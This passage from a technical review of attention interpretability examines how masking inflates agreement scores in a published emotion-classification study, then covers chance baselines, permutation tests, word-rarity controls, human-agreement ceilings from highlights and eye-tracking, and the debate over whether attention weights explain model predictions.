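| DepecheMood++, SemEval-2007 | 0.8092 | 0.8203 | 0.8981 |
| EmoWordNet, REN-10k | 0.8497 | 0.8010 | 0.8901 |
| EmoWordNet, RENh-4k | 0.6988 | 0.6606 | 0.7205 |
| EmoWordNet, SemEval-2007 | 0.8040 | 0.7919 | 0.8624 |

Anoop and colleagues concluded that their attention mechanism "highly relies on emotion words and named entities". They noted that even the lowest AUC, 0.6988, is above 0.5, and that the scores followed the quality of the predictions, with REN-10k at the top and RENh-4k at the bottom.

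Besides this table, their evidence includes the example maps and a test showing that emotion scores are useful for the task. In that test, a simple network given only each text's total DepecheMood++ score for each emotion picked the right top emotion for 53.80% of the REN-10k test texts. But that network had no attention weights. The table is the only evidence about where the attention falls across whole datasets, so it matters whether its scores measure what they appear to measure.

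### How masking raises the scores

The sentence from the previous section shows the effect.

| | The | food | was | cold | but | staff | were | wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Reference map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Masked map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

In the full attention map, "food" has more weight than "cold", and this one mistake lowers the AUC to 0.92. Masking sets the weight of "food" to zero, so "cold" now outranks it and the AUC rises to 1.

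The same thing happens in any text. Let $k$ be the number of marked words and $h$ the share of them that have a non-zero weight. In the masked map, a marked word with some weight outranks every unmarked word, however small that weight is. A marked word with no weight ties with every unmarked word, and ties count half. The AUC is therefore $h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h)$. In the binary version, $hk$ words have a one, and all of them are marked. The three scores become

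$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1+h}{2}, \qquad \cos = \frac{hk}{\sqrt{hk}\,\sqrt{k}} = \sqrt{h}, \qquad \text{hit rate} = h$$

If 64% of the marked words have some weight, for example, the AUC is 0.82, the cosine is 0.80 and the hit rate is 0.64. All three scores are determined by that one percentage, so three high scores are no more convincing than one. The AUC also can't fall below 0.5, whatever the model does, so we learn nothing from 0.6988 being above 0.5.

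The next table gives the scores for four very different attention maps of the same sentence. In the third map, "The" has a weight of 0.90, "cold" and "wonderful" have 0.01 each, and the other five words have 0.016 each. In the fourth, every word except "wonderful" has a weight of exactly zero, which can happen after rounding.

| Attention map | AUC, full map | AUC, masked | Cosine, masked | Hit rate, masked |
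|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly all on "The" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All on "wonderful" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The third map gives both marked words less attention than every other word, which is the worst possible order, yet masking raises its AUC from 0 to 1. Masking lowers the score of only one map, the one that puts all its attention on a decisive word.

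The uniform-attention model from the accuracy test would also score 1 wherever the scores can be computed. It predicted readers' emotions less accurately than the real model on every dataset, yet it would score higher in all 18 cells of the published table.

With masking, attention to irrelevant words doesn't lower the score unless it reduces a marked word's weight to zero. If words such as "says" and "almost" are unmarked, masking therefore hides the model's attention to them, which Anoop and colleagues blamed for many of its errors.

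The definitions also imply that every score in the table should be exactly 1, because a softmax gives every word some weight and $h$ should therefore be 1 in every text. The published hit rates run from 0.72 to 0.90, which implies that 10% to 28% of marked words had no weight. Some rounding or cut-off must have produced those zeros, but the paper doesn't state one.

With a cut-off, $h$ depends heavily on how evenly the model spreads its attention. With DepecheMood++, the hit rate is 0.90 on REN-10k and 0.76 on RENh-4k, though their texts are about equally long. The model may have picked out emotional words better in REN-10k. It may also have had flatter attention there, so that fewer weights fell below the cut-off. The masked scores can't distinguish these explanations, which also weakens the evidence linking the scores to the quality of the predictions. That evidence comes from only three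 datasets, which would fall in the same order on both measures by chance one time in six.

### The published scores do not fit the definitions

The formulas let us check whether the table's scores are consistent with each other. A number between 0 and 1 is never larger than its square root, so a text's cosine, $\sqrt{h}$, can't be lower than its hit rate, $h$, and the same holds for averages over the same texts. An average of square roots also can't exceed the square root of the average, so each published hit rate gives both a lower and an upper limit for the average cosine, and it also implies an AUC.

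| Lexicon and dataset | Cosine allowed by the hit rate | Published cosine | AUC implied by the hit rate | Published AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepecheMood++, REN-10k | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| DepecheMood++, RENh-4k | 0.76 to 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| DepecheMood++, SemEval-2007 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| EmoWordNet, REN-10k | 0.89 to 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| EmoWordNet, RENh-4k | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
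| EmoWordNet, SemEval-2007 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

All six cosines are below the lowest value the definitions allow, and all six AUCs are below the implied value. The differences are far too large for rounding to explain, so either at least some of the published scores come from a different calculation than the one the paper describes, or the table contains an error.

The mismatch in the AUCs is slightly weaker evidence, because the average AUC may cover different texts than the average hit rate. Texts in which every word is marked have no AUC, so the software may have skipped them. If those texts had unusually high hit rates, the average AUC would be lower than the table implies. But to explain the mismatch for REN-10k with EmoWordNet, at least 63% of the texts would need to have every word marked. That is hard to believe, because the texts average 30 words and the lexicon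 contains only 53% of the dataset's distinct words. Skipped texts can't explain the cosines, because the printed formulas average cosine and hit rate over the same texts.

### What may have happened

Without the code, we can only guess how the scores came about. The simplest guess is that somebody swapped the cosine and hit-rate rows in the table. All six cosines would then fall within their limits. On REN-10k, for instance, the hit rate would be 0.8296, which allows a cosine of up to 0.91, and the cosine would be 0.9043. But the AUCs would still be too low.

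*Textual Affect* (Kadan, 2023), the doctoral thesis of the 2022 paper's first author, also provides evidence against a simple swap. It repeats the definitions and applies them to a second model. One of its pairs of scores, 0.8490 for cosine and 0.9413 for hit rate, is impossible in either order because the square root of 0.8490 is only 0.92.

The program may have calculated the cosine from the masked weights rather than their binary version. Uneven weights among the marked words would then lower the cosine without changing the hit rate. In the food sentence, the cosine would be 0.95 instead of 1. This could explain every cosine in the table, but not the AUCs, which already use the masked weights and depend only on their order.

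The program may have used the full attention map for some scores, despite the printed definitions. If it did so for AUC, the values of 0.70 to 0.88 would be evidence that marked words tend to outrank unmarked ones. It is less likely to have done so for cosine. The cosine of a full binary map is the square root of the product of hit rate and precision, so the RENh-4k scores with DepecheMood++ would imply a precision of about 0.61. With a hit rate of 0.76, precision could be that low only if roughly a third or more of the words were unmarked, but DepecheMood++ contains 88% of the distinct words in that dataset.

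It is also unclear which dataset the scores come from. Kadan reports six scores for the original model on REN-20k, which is larger than REN-10k and has different lexicon coverage. All six match the 2022 scores on REN-10k to four decimals. Two datasets are very unlikely to produce such a match, so the scores printed for one may belong to the other.

The availability statement in the 2022 paper lists the datasets but no code. *REDAffectiveLM*, the follow-up study by Anoop, Deepak and colleagues, has a project page that links to a code repository, which is the natural place to start. Anyone who wants to rely on the published scores should check which map the program passes to the AUC function and what cut-off turns a weight into a zero. It would also help to know how the program treats texts in which every word is marked.

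### Scoring the full attention map

The researchers can correct the inflated scores by computing AUC against the same reference map with the model's weights for all the words, marked and unmarked. They don't need to retrain the model if they have kept the attention maps. Readers can't correct the scores from the published table, because masking has removed the weights they would need.

Cosine needs a similar change. The binary attention map should have a one for every word above the cut-off, including unmarked words, so that attention to the wrong words lowers the cosine. Removing the mask doesn't change hit rate, so precision should still be reported with it.

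Removing the mask doesn't fix a poor reference map, so a lexicon as large as DepecheMood++ would still have to be replaced with a more selective one.

A masked map is still useful for questions about the marked words alone, such as whether "furious" gets more weight than "annoyed". A researcher would answer that by comparing the weights with the lexicon's intensity scores. A reference map of ones and zeros wouldn't work, because both words have a one.

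You can easily detect this error in someone else's program by giving every word in a text the same weight and rerunning the scoring code. The text must have both marked and unmarked words. The AUC should be 0.5. If it is 1, the code is masking the attention map before scoring it.

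## Judging whether a score is high: chance, controls and human agreement

An AUC of 0.70, correctly computed from the full attention map, is poor if a rule that uses only parts of speech reaches 0.72 on the same texts, but good if two people who highlight those texts reach only 0.74 against each other. Judging a score therefore requires a floor, which comes from maps made without knowledge of the task, and a ceiling, which usually comes from comparing people's highlights with each other.

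### Shuffled attention and the permutation test

The simplest chance baseline is the average score after shuffling each text's attention weights among its words while leaving the reference map unchanged. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights, which affect cosine similarity. In the earlier example, "The food was cold but staff were wonderful", the classifier's actual attention has a cosine of 0.71 with the reference map. Uniform attention scores 0.50, while shuffled attention averages only 0.40 because uneven weights lengthen the attention vector without, on average, putting more weight on the marked words.

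The score expected by chance varies between datasets. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measured agreement with human highlights by average precision, whose chance level is roughly the share of words that people highlighted. Going by the paper's word counts, that share was about 7% in movie reviews, 19% in sentence pairs and 49% in tweets. An average precision of 0.5 would therefore be far above chance for movie reviews but close to chance for tweets.

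Shuffling also shows how often chance alone produces a score at least as high as the real one. This is called a permutation test. Two marks can fall on eight words in 28 ways. With the weights of the food sentence, the actual marks, on "wonderful" and "cold", give an AUC of 11/12. The only other placement that reaches 11/12 is on "wonderful" and "food", which gives an AUC of 1, so p is 2/28, or about 0.07. Even a perfect ranking would only lower p to 1/28, or about 0.036, so one short sentence provides little evidence.

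A whole test set can. The researcher shuffles the weights within every text, averages the AUC over all texts, and repeats this thousands of times. If $m$ of $R$ shuffles give an average at least as high as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1+m}{1+R}$$

For a text of $n$ words without ties, of which $k$ are marked, the standard deviation of the AUC under shuffling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{12\,k\,(n-k)}}$$

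By chance alone, the AUC for an eight-word text with two marked words has a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard deviation of the average is 0.025 over 100 such texts and 0.0025 over 10,000. With 10,000 texts, an average AUC of 0.51 would therefore be four standard deviations above the 0.5 expected by chance. Agreement that weak is of no practical interest despite its tiny p-value, so the p-value can't replace the score.

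### Controls for the kind of word

The permutation test rules out only chance. A model that gave high weights to every noun and adjective would pass easily, because people rarely mark "the" or "was" as decisive. Other controls test explanations like this one.

| Control | How to make it | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled attention | Permute the weights within each text | The weights match the marks by luck |
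| Untrained model | Use the same network with random weights | The network's design favours certain positions or words |
| Word rarity | Weight each word by the negative logarithm of its frequency in general text | The model favours rare words, and marked words tend to be rare |
| Matched reference map | Mark other words with the same part of speech and similar frequency | The model favours adjectives, say, whether or not they are decisive |

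Atanasova and colleagues kept untrained copies of their networks to check whether explanation methods produce different maps for models that work differently. On sentence pairs, the untrained transformer scored 0.17 at the task and the trained one 0.89. Such copies also make a good baseline for agreement, because if the untrained network's attention matches the reference map just as well, training didn't produce the match. For a model like BERT, which has already learned from a large body of general text, a second copy should keep that learning and skip only the training on the task.

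The rarity control can be hard to beat. "Wonderful" and "cold" are probably the two rarest words in the food sentence. If so, rarity alone would reach an AUC of 1, above the model's 0.92.

*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) included this control in a comparison with eye-tracking data. Twelve people read 400 sentences from movie reviews and searched 407 sentences from Wikipedia for relations between the people and things named in them. For each sentence, the study correlated how long readers looked at each word with several predictors. These included the E-Z Reader, a hand-built model of eye movements, and attention flow, a relative of rollout that treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between the layers.

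| Rank correlation with reading time | Movie reviews | Wikipedia relations |
|---|---|---|
| Word rarity | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| BERT attention flow, before training on the task | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| BERT attention flow, after training on the task | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| BERT last-layer attention, before training on the task | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| BERT last-layer attention, after training on the task | 0.03 | 0.08 |

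The correlation of 0.63 for movie reviews is less impressive than it looks, because a table of word frequencies does as well. It also didn't rise when BERT learned to classify sentiment. On the Wikipedia sentences, attention flow clearly beat word rarity, so it captures something beyond rarity there, but that advantage was also present before BERT learned the task.

People look longer at rare words, so word rarity is an especially hard control for attention to beat when the human reference is gaze. It may be easier to beat when the reference is highlights or a lexicon. Gaze also needs a control for word length, because total reading time correlated with length at 0.43 in *OASST-ETC Dataset*.

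Matched reference maps are harder to make because many texts contain no suitable match. In the food sentence, for example, both adjectives are already marked. With a lexicon, the researcher can match the whole list instead of each text. For each listed word, they draw an unlisted word with the same part of speech and a similar frequency, then mark the texts with this sham lexicon. Repeating the draw a few hundred times gives a range of scores. If the real lexicon's AUC falls within that range, the model attends more to a type of word that happens to include emotional ones.

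### Repeating the training

Resampling the test texts shows how much one trained model's score depends on the choice of texts. But the same network trained from another random starting point, or seed, can distribute its attention differently. A claim about a type of model therefore needs several training runs, and a confidence interval that accounts for variation between runs as well as between texts.

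Suppose five runs give AUCs of 0.66, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.74. Their mean is 0.70 and their standard deviation is 0.029. The 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.78 times 0.029 divided by the square root of five, or about 0.66 to 0.74. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A rival model that scored 0.72 in a single run would not be demonstrably better.

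Brandl and colleagues trained each model five times. *Disagreeing Rationales* instead used one fixed seed so that others could reproduce the results. With only one seed, it is hard to know whether small gaps would remain if the models were retrained with a different seed. For example, two versions of a model had areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.753 and 0.764.

### Three readers for every review

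Sen and colleagues provided the best-known ceiling for text classification by having several people highlight the same reviews. In the first of two pilots, people spent 44 seconds on 50-word reviews and marked 9 words, and spent 70 seconds on 100-word reviews and marked 13. The researchers took this as a sign that people weren't marking at random.

In the second pilot, eight people tried two procedures. In one they highlighted words while reading, and in the other they read the whole review, decided on its sentiment, then read it again to highlight. Agreement was 69% with the first procedure and 73% with the second. Half the participants preferred each. A four-point difference among eight people is weak evidence, but Sen and colleagues used the second procedure for everyone in the main study. Deciding first may make highlights more consistent partly because people are justifying a decision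 they have already made.

For the main study, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, judged each of 5,000 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neither and highlighted the words that indicated their choice. The resulting maps of highlighted words are available in WPI's *YELP-HAT Dataset*. Sen and colleagues combined the three maps of each review into a consensus map of the words all three workers highlighted and a union map of the words any of them highlighted. They used AUC to score the attention of two recurrent networks against each of these maps.

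| AUC | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person against another | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Bidirectional network, single person | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
| Bidirectional network, consensus map | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Bidirectional network, union map | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| One-directional network, single person | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |
| One-directional network, consensus map | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

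On short reviews, the bidirectional network's attention matched the words people highlighted almost as well as people matched each other, while the one-directional network's attention did only slightly better than chance. Yet their accuracies were similar, at 93% and 91%. A network can therefore classify reviews well without attending to the words people highlight, because its hidden states also carry information about other words.

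People also agreed less on long reviews, but this explains only part of the network's decline. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the average agreement between people, the bidirectional network's score against single readers falls from 0.81 at 50 words to 0.68 at 100 and 0.55 at 200.

### What part of speech explains

Sen and colleagues next asked whether people and networks favour the same parts of speech. They took as many of the network's top words as the person had highlighted, counted the nouns, adjectives and so on, and correlated the two sets of shares. On 50-word reviews, the bidirectional network reached 0.99, which looks nearly perfect, but random selection already reached 0.85. They therefore rescaled the scores so that random selection gets 0 and a perfect match 1:

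$$\text{adjusted} = \frac{r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{random}}}{1 - r_{\text{random}}}$$

The bidirectional network then scored 0.91, and the one-directional network scored 0.54. On 200-word reviews, random selection reached 0.90, and the two networks scored about the same, 0.36 and 0.37.

Random selection does so well because nouns are the largest class both in the reviews and among the highlighted words. The paper lists nouns as 38% of the consensus words and 9.5% of all words, and adjectives as 24% and 2%. However, the listed shares for all words add up to 32% instead of 100%. If every share is too small by the same factor, nouns make up 29% of the reviews and adjectives 6%. People would then favour adjectives about fourfold, rather than twelvefold as the listed shares suggest.

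The paper doesn't report a floor for the AUC, but these corrected shares can be used to estimate one. A rule that ranks adjectives first, then nouns, verbs and adverbs, and all other words last, without using their meanings, would get an AUC of about 0.72 against the consensus maps for 50-word reviews. The bidirectional network gets 0.79, so part of speech alone is enough to get about three quarters of its lead over chance. The estimate is rough because it pools words across reviews. Running the rule on the published dataset would give the exact figure.

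The last comparison took the meaning of words into account. Sen and colleagues used Hu and Liu's word lists to identify the sentiment of the selected words, then divided the number whose sentiment was opposite to the review's by the number whose sentiment matched it.

| Opposite-sentiment words per same-sentiment word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Bidirectional network | 0.04 | 0.19 |
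| One-directional network | 0.06 | 2.28 |

In negative reviews, people marked one positive word for every five negative ones, a ratio of 0.20. The paper's text mistakenly describes this ratio as people choosing more positive words than negative ones. The bidirectional network's ratio was almost the same as people's, while the one-directional network selected more than twice as many positive words as negative ones.

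The score of 2.28 is hard to judge because this measure has no random control. Negative reviews often contain praise, and word lists don't account for negation. One review on WPI's page begins "Food is good, but service terrible" and later describes the place as "not clean". The lists would match three positive words in it ("good" twice and "clean") and two negative ones ("terrible" and "ruined"), so random selection would score about 1.5.

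### Why agreement between people is not a strict upper limit

The bidirectional network scored 0.79 against the consensus map on short reviews, while two people scored 0.73 to 0.75 against each other. This doesn't show that the network agreed with people better than they agreed with each other, because the consensus map contains only the easiest words, the roughly five per review that every annotator marked. An annotator who marked ten words in a 50-word review would have marked all five, plus five of the other 45, and would score an AUC of 0.94 against the map.

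That figure is too high, because the person's own marks helped to make the map. DeYoung and colleagues likewise compared each individual with a majority vote that included that individual's vote. If three people marked words by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, but an outsider would match it only 50% of the time. To get a fairer ceiling, researchers can leave one person out and score both that person and the model against a map made from the others' marks.

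The form of the maps also favours the model, because people's maps contain only ones and zeros and so have many ties, while attention weights rarely tie. If two people mark 10 and 12 words of a 50-word review, an AUC of 0.73 between them means that they shared about six words, compared with 2.4 by chance. To compare the model in the same format, a researcher can turn its top 12 words into ones and the rest into zeros. This would usually lower its AUC, so the network was probably further from human agreement than the gap between 0.70 and 0.74 suggests.

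A graded attention map can agree with human readers more closely than they agree with each other. Suppose half of all readers mark only "cold" in "The soup was cold and bland", and the other half mark only "bland". Two readers who chose the same word have an AUC of 1, and two who chose differently have 0.4, so the average is 0.7. A model that divides its attention equally between the two words scores 0.9 against every reader. It scores higher only because it gives weight to both words, which the readers' instructions or habits prevented them from doing.

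### Comparing attention with eye movements

Eye-tracking produces graded maps and records people as they read, so they don't have to justify a decision afterwards. Zhao, Zhang and Zhang used eye-tracking data to study sentiment classification in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022). They used the same movie-review sentences as Brandl and colleagues, plus 392 film reviews, tweets and sarcastic quotations that seven people had read and labelled. They applied attention directly to the word vectors, without a recurrent network, so each weight applied to one word rather than a mixture of words.

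The model's four highest-weighted words included about 50% of the readers' four most-viewed words in the first collection and about 40% in the second. In a 16-word sentence, two random sets of four words would overlap by 25% on average, so the agreement is above chance but moderate.

Zhao and colleagues also compared each part of speech's share of the top words with its share of the sentence, so that 1 means no preference. For the top three words, the rate for adjectives was:

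| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Model attention | 1.67 | 2.87 |
| Readers' eyes, across four measures | 1.83–2.07 | 1.66–1.79 |
| Random attention | 1.13 | 1.10 |

The model favoured adjectives slightly less than readers did in the first collection and much more in the second. Random attention should average 1, so its departures from 1 show how much a single random draw can vary. For adverbs in the first collection, the model and random attention both scored 1.11, which weakens the paper's general conclusion that attention picks out adverbs.

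Zhao and colleagues averaged the absolute values of their rank correlations, so even random weights would give an average above zero. For a sentence of $n$ words, the average expected by chance is about $0.8/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.21 for 16 words. The model's attention correlated with random weights at 0.22 and 0.20 in the two collections. A reader who expected chance to give zero would mistake values like these for weak agreement. Averaging the signed correlations avoids this problem.

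Gaze also reflects much that is unrelated to the task. In the 2022 study by Brandl and colleagues, people read 48 of the Wikipedia sentences twice, once normally and once while looking for relations, and their two sets of reading times correlated at 0.72. BERT's attention flow correlated at 0.69 with normal reading and 0.62 with reading for the task. As with the free-viewing program for pictures, a good match with human gaze can mostly reflect how people look at text or pictures in general.

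Poor recordings also lower the ceiling set by human agreement. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) recorded people through their webcams as they looked for answers to questions in short passages. It tested how well gaze and several maps from transformers ranked the words of the correct answer. Gaze reached an AUC of about 0.6 in English and Spanish and 0.7 in German, while attention mostly stayed below 0.65. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output score back through the layers to the words, ranged from 0.67 to 0.96.

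Gaze is not a true ceiling, because relevance propagation exceeded it. The cameras were often inaccurate, and a group of volunteers with better recordings reached a median of 0.77 to 0.81 on some of the English texts. The match was also worse when the answer came late in the passage. The researchers suggest that people stop reading once they find the answer, so early answers stand out more clearly. A control that favours early words would therefore be useful with gaze data.

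Despite these problems, gaze and marked answers ranked the explanation methods similarly in 9 of 12 combinations of model and language, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.97. So webcam gaze may be good enough for choosing between methods, even where its AUC is a poor guide to how good the best one is. How strong the agreement looks also depends on the score used. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.81 between people's gaze and heat maps that GPT-4o produced for 33 images, but a correlation of only 0.52.

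### Noise or legitimate disagreement

How to interpret a ceiling set by human agreement depends on why readers disagree. If they disagree because they slip or lose concentration, their differences are noise. Averaging over more readers would then come closer to a single right answer, and a model could reasonably score higher against that average than any one reader does. But if readers have good reasons to choose different words, there is no single right answer, and the average may not match any reader's choices.

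The workers who annotated the Yelp data earned more by finishing more tasks, which encouraged haste, but they also sometimes had good reason to disagree. Three people labelled one review positive, negative and neither. It recommended the restaurant to anyone who wanted a quick meal and told everyone else to look elsewhere. The reader who chose "positive" highlighted "go for it", and the one who chose "negative" highlighted "otherwise look elsewhere", so each highlight was right for its label.

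Other differences between annotators reflect only how much they tend to mark. In the study, one person marked the strongest single words in a review, while another highlighted whole sentences. The two may agree completely about the evidence but still have a low overlap score. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) calls someone who marks generously a lumper. When its researchers used highlights to train hate speech classifiers, they preferred the union of several people's marks to the marks of one person, who might mark too little. A union is less suitable as a test, because it treats a word one person highlighted by accident the same as a word everyone chose.

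*Disagreeing Rationales* reports annotator agreement on two hate speech datasets, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For English posts with three annotators each, agreement was 0.42 on labels and 0.49 on highlighted words. For Portuguese comments annotated by two experts, it was 0.75 on labels and 0.62 on highlighted words. In one English example, the annotators highlighted different words because they disagreed about what kind of post it was. Two called it hate speech and mostly marked the groups it attacked, while the third called it merely offensive and also marked "idiot".

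People can also agree on the label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) studied written explanations of how two sentences relate, and measured agreement on the label separately from agreement on the type of reasoning. Similarity in wording was more closely tied to sharing a type of reasoning than to sharing a label, although the differences were small. Discarding texts with disputed labels will therefore not remove all legitimate disagreement about which words are decisive.

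A researcher can estimate how much of the disagreement between readers is noise by asking the same readers to mark some of the texts again a few weeks later. If they differ from their own earlier marks as much as from other readers' marks, the disagreement is mostly noise, and averaging over more readers makes sense. If their marks stay stable, it is better to score the model against each reader separately and report the range, because an average AUC of 0.70 could mean 0.70 against every reader, or 0.90 against half and 0.50 against the rest.

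## Checking whether the marked words drive the prediction

A model's attention can match the reference map as well as people match each other, even if the marked words have no effect on the model's prediction. To test for an effect, a researcher has to change the text and see whether the prediction changes.

### Four explanations for two scores

The table shows four made-up reviews, each with one marked word.

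| Review | Marked word | Most-attended word | Edit that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was bland | bland | bland | "bland" to "tasty" |
| A dull film, 3 out of 10 | dull | dull | "3" to "8" |
| Superb fish. Sent from my phone | superb | phone | deleting "phone" |
| The lovely waiter forgot our order | lovely | forgot | "forgot" to "remembered" |

The soup and film reviews have equally high overlap scores. The model uses the marked word in the soup review, but in the film review it relies on the rating, which can reach the final layer through the hidden state at "dull". In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) cite a real case in which BERT classifiers trained on movie reviews learned to largely ignore the rest of the text when it contained a rating like "3 out of 10".

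The fish review gets a low score because the model relies on a spurious cue. Suppose complaints in its training data came mostly from phones, so the model wrongly classifies this review as negative. The waiter review gets an equally low score because the reference map is wrong. The lexicon marks "lovely" but not "forgot", which is the better evidence.

Replacing the marked word distinguishes the soup review from the film review, but not the fish review from the waiter review, because the predictions for the last two both depend on an unmarked word. To tell those two apart, someone has to judge whether "phone" or "forgot" is good evidence about a restaurant.

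### The case against attention as explanation

The best-known dispute about attention began in 2019 with experiments that changed the attention weights but not the text. Jain and Wallace first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which they computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output when the word is deleted.

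Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the average τ for a bidirectional network and for a simpler model that processes each word separately. Ranges cover the two predicted classes.

| Kendall's τ with attention | Gradients | Leave-one-out | Gradients, words processed separately |
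|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full movie reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

A τ of 0.37 means the two measures order a little over two thirds of word pairs the same way, compared with half for unrelated measures. One objection is that most words in a review hardly matter, so their order is nearly arbitrary and lowers τ. Jain and Wallace replied that this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was generally much higher. They conceded that attention might still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words.

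Their other experiments tested whether different attention would have produced a different prediction. They shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing the hidden states. In one negative movie review, the model put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01 for positive sentiment. Shuffling the weights changed that score by a median of only 0.006.

They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that focused on "was" instead of "waste", and the model's output was still 0.01. Such alternatives existed for many texts. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few specific words indicate the diagnosis.

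The formula for the output shows why such alternatives are easy to find. For two classes, the final layer computes

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i z_i\Big)$$

where $z_i$ is the evidence that the final layer finds in hidden state $i$, including any constant term, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The weights sum to one, so the total always lies between the smallest and largest $z_i$. Suppose the recurrent network has spread the evidence in "The soup was cold and bland" so evenly that every $z_i$ is between 1.9 and 2.1. Any attention map then gives a probability between 0.87 and 0.89, including one that puts all its weight on "The". If the model processes words separately, $z_i$ might be 6 for "bland" and 0 for "The", and moving all the weight from one to the other would lower the probability from 0.998 to 0.5.

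In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the more modest claim that attention identifies the hidden states that matter to the final layer. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings.

Zeroing the largest weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one, which supports attention as a measure of importance. But in the vast majority of texts, zeroing the largest weight didn't change the decision, even in models whose final attention layer had only about ten sentences to choose from. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread across the text. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

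They then removed hidden states until the decision changed, either in order of attention or in order of the gradient with respect to each attention weight. If attention ranked the states well, removing them in that order should change the decision after few removals. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between positions, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. When the attention layer covered all the words of a text, changing the decision often required removing a surprisingly large share of the states.

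Much of this result arises because each hidden state mixes in information from neighbouring words. Decisions changed sooner when each hidden state covered only a word and its close neighbours, and sooner still when it covered only the word itself. In those simplest models, attention ranked words by importance about as well as gradients did, or better. The bidirectional networks common in overlap tests are therefore among the models whose attention weights are least informative about the individual words they fall on.

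### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, whereas Jain and Wallace set them freely for each text. An average movie review in their data has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single output. Unsurprisingly, some combination works, but a trained model might never produce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

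"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four checks. One is to train the model with uniform attention, which Anoop and colleagues later did with their emotion model. On the task of telling business news from world news, this barely changed the F1 score, from 0.964 to 0.960, so it means little that shuffling the attention weights changes few predictions there. On the task of identifying diabetes from patient notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another check is to retrain the model from different random seeds to see how much attention normally varies. For notes from patients without diabetes, it varied so much that finding different weights with nearly the same predictions seemed less remarkable.

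A third check transfers the attention weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this classifier too. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Movie-review sentences | Full movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
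| From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better on every task with the recurrent network's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself, though only slightly better on movie-review sentences. This is good evidence that attention tends to fall on informative words. It doesn't show that the recurrent network relied on those words, because the simple classifier is a different model and has no other way to get the information.

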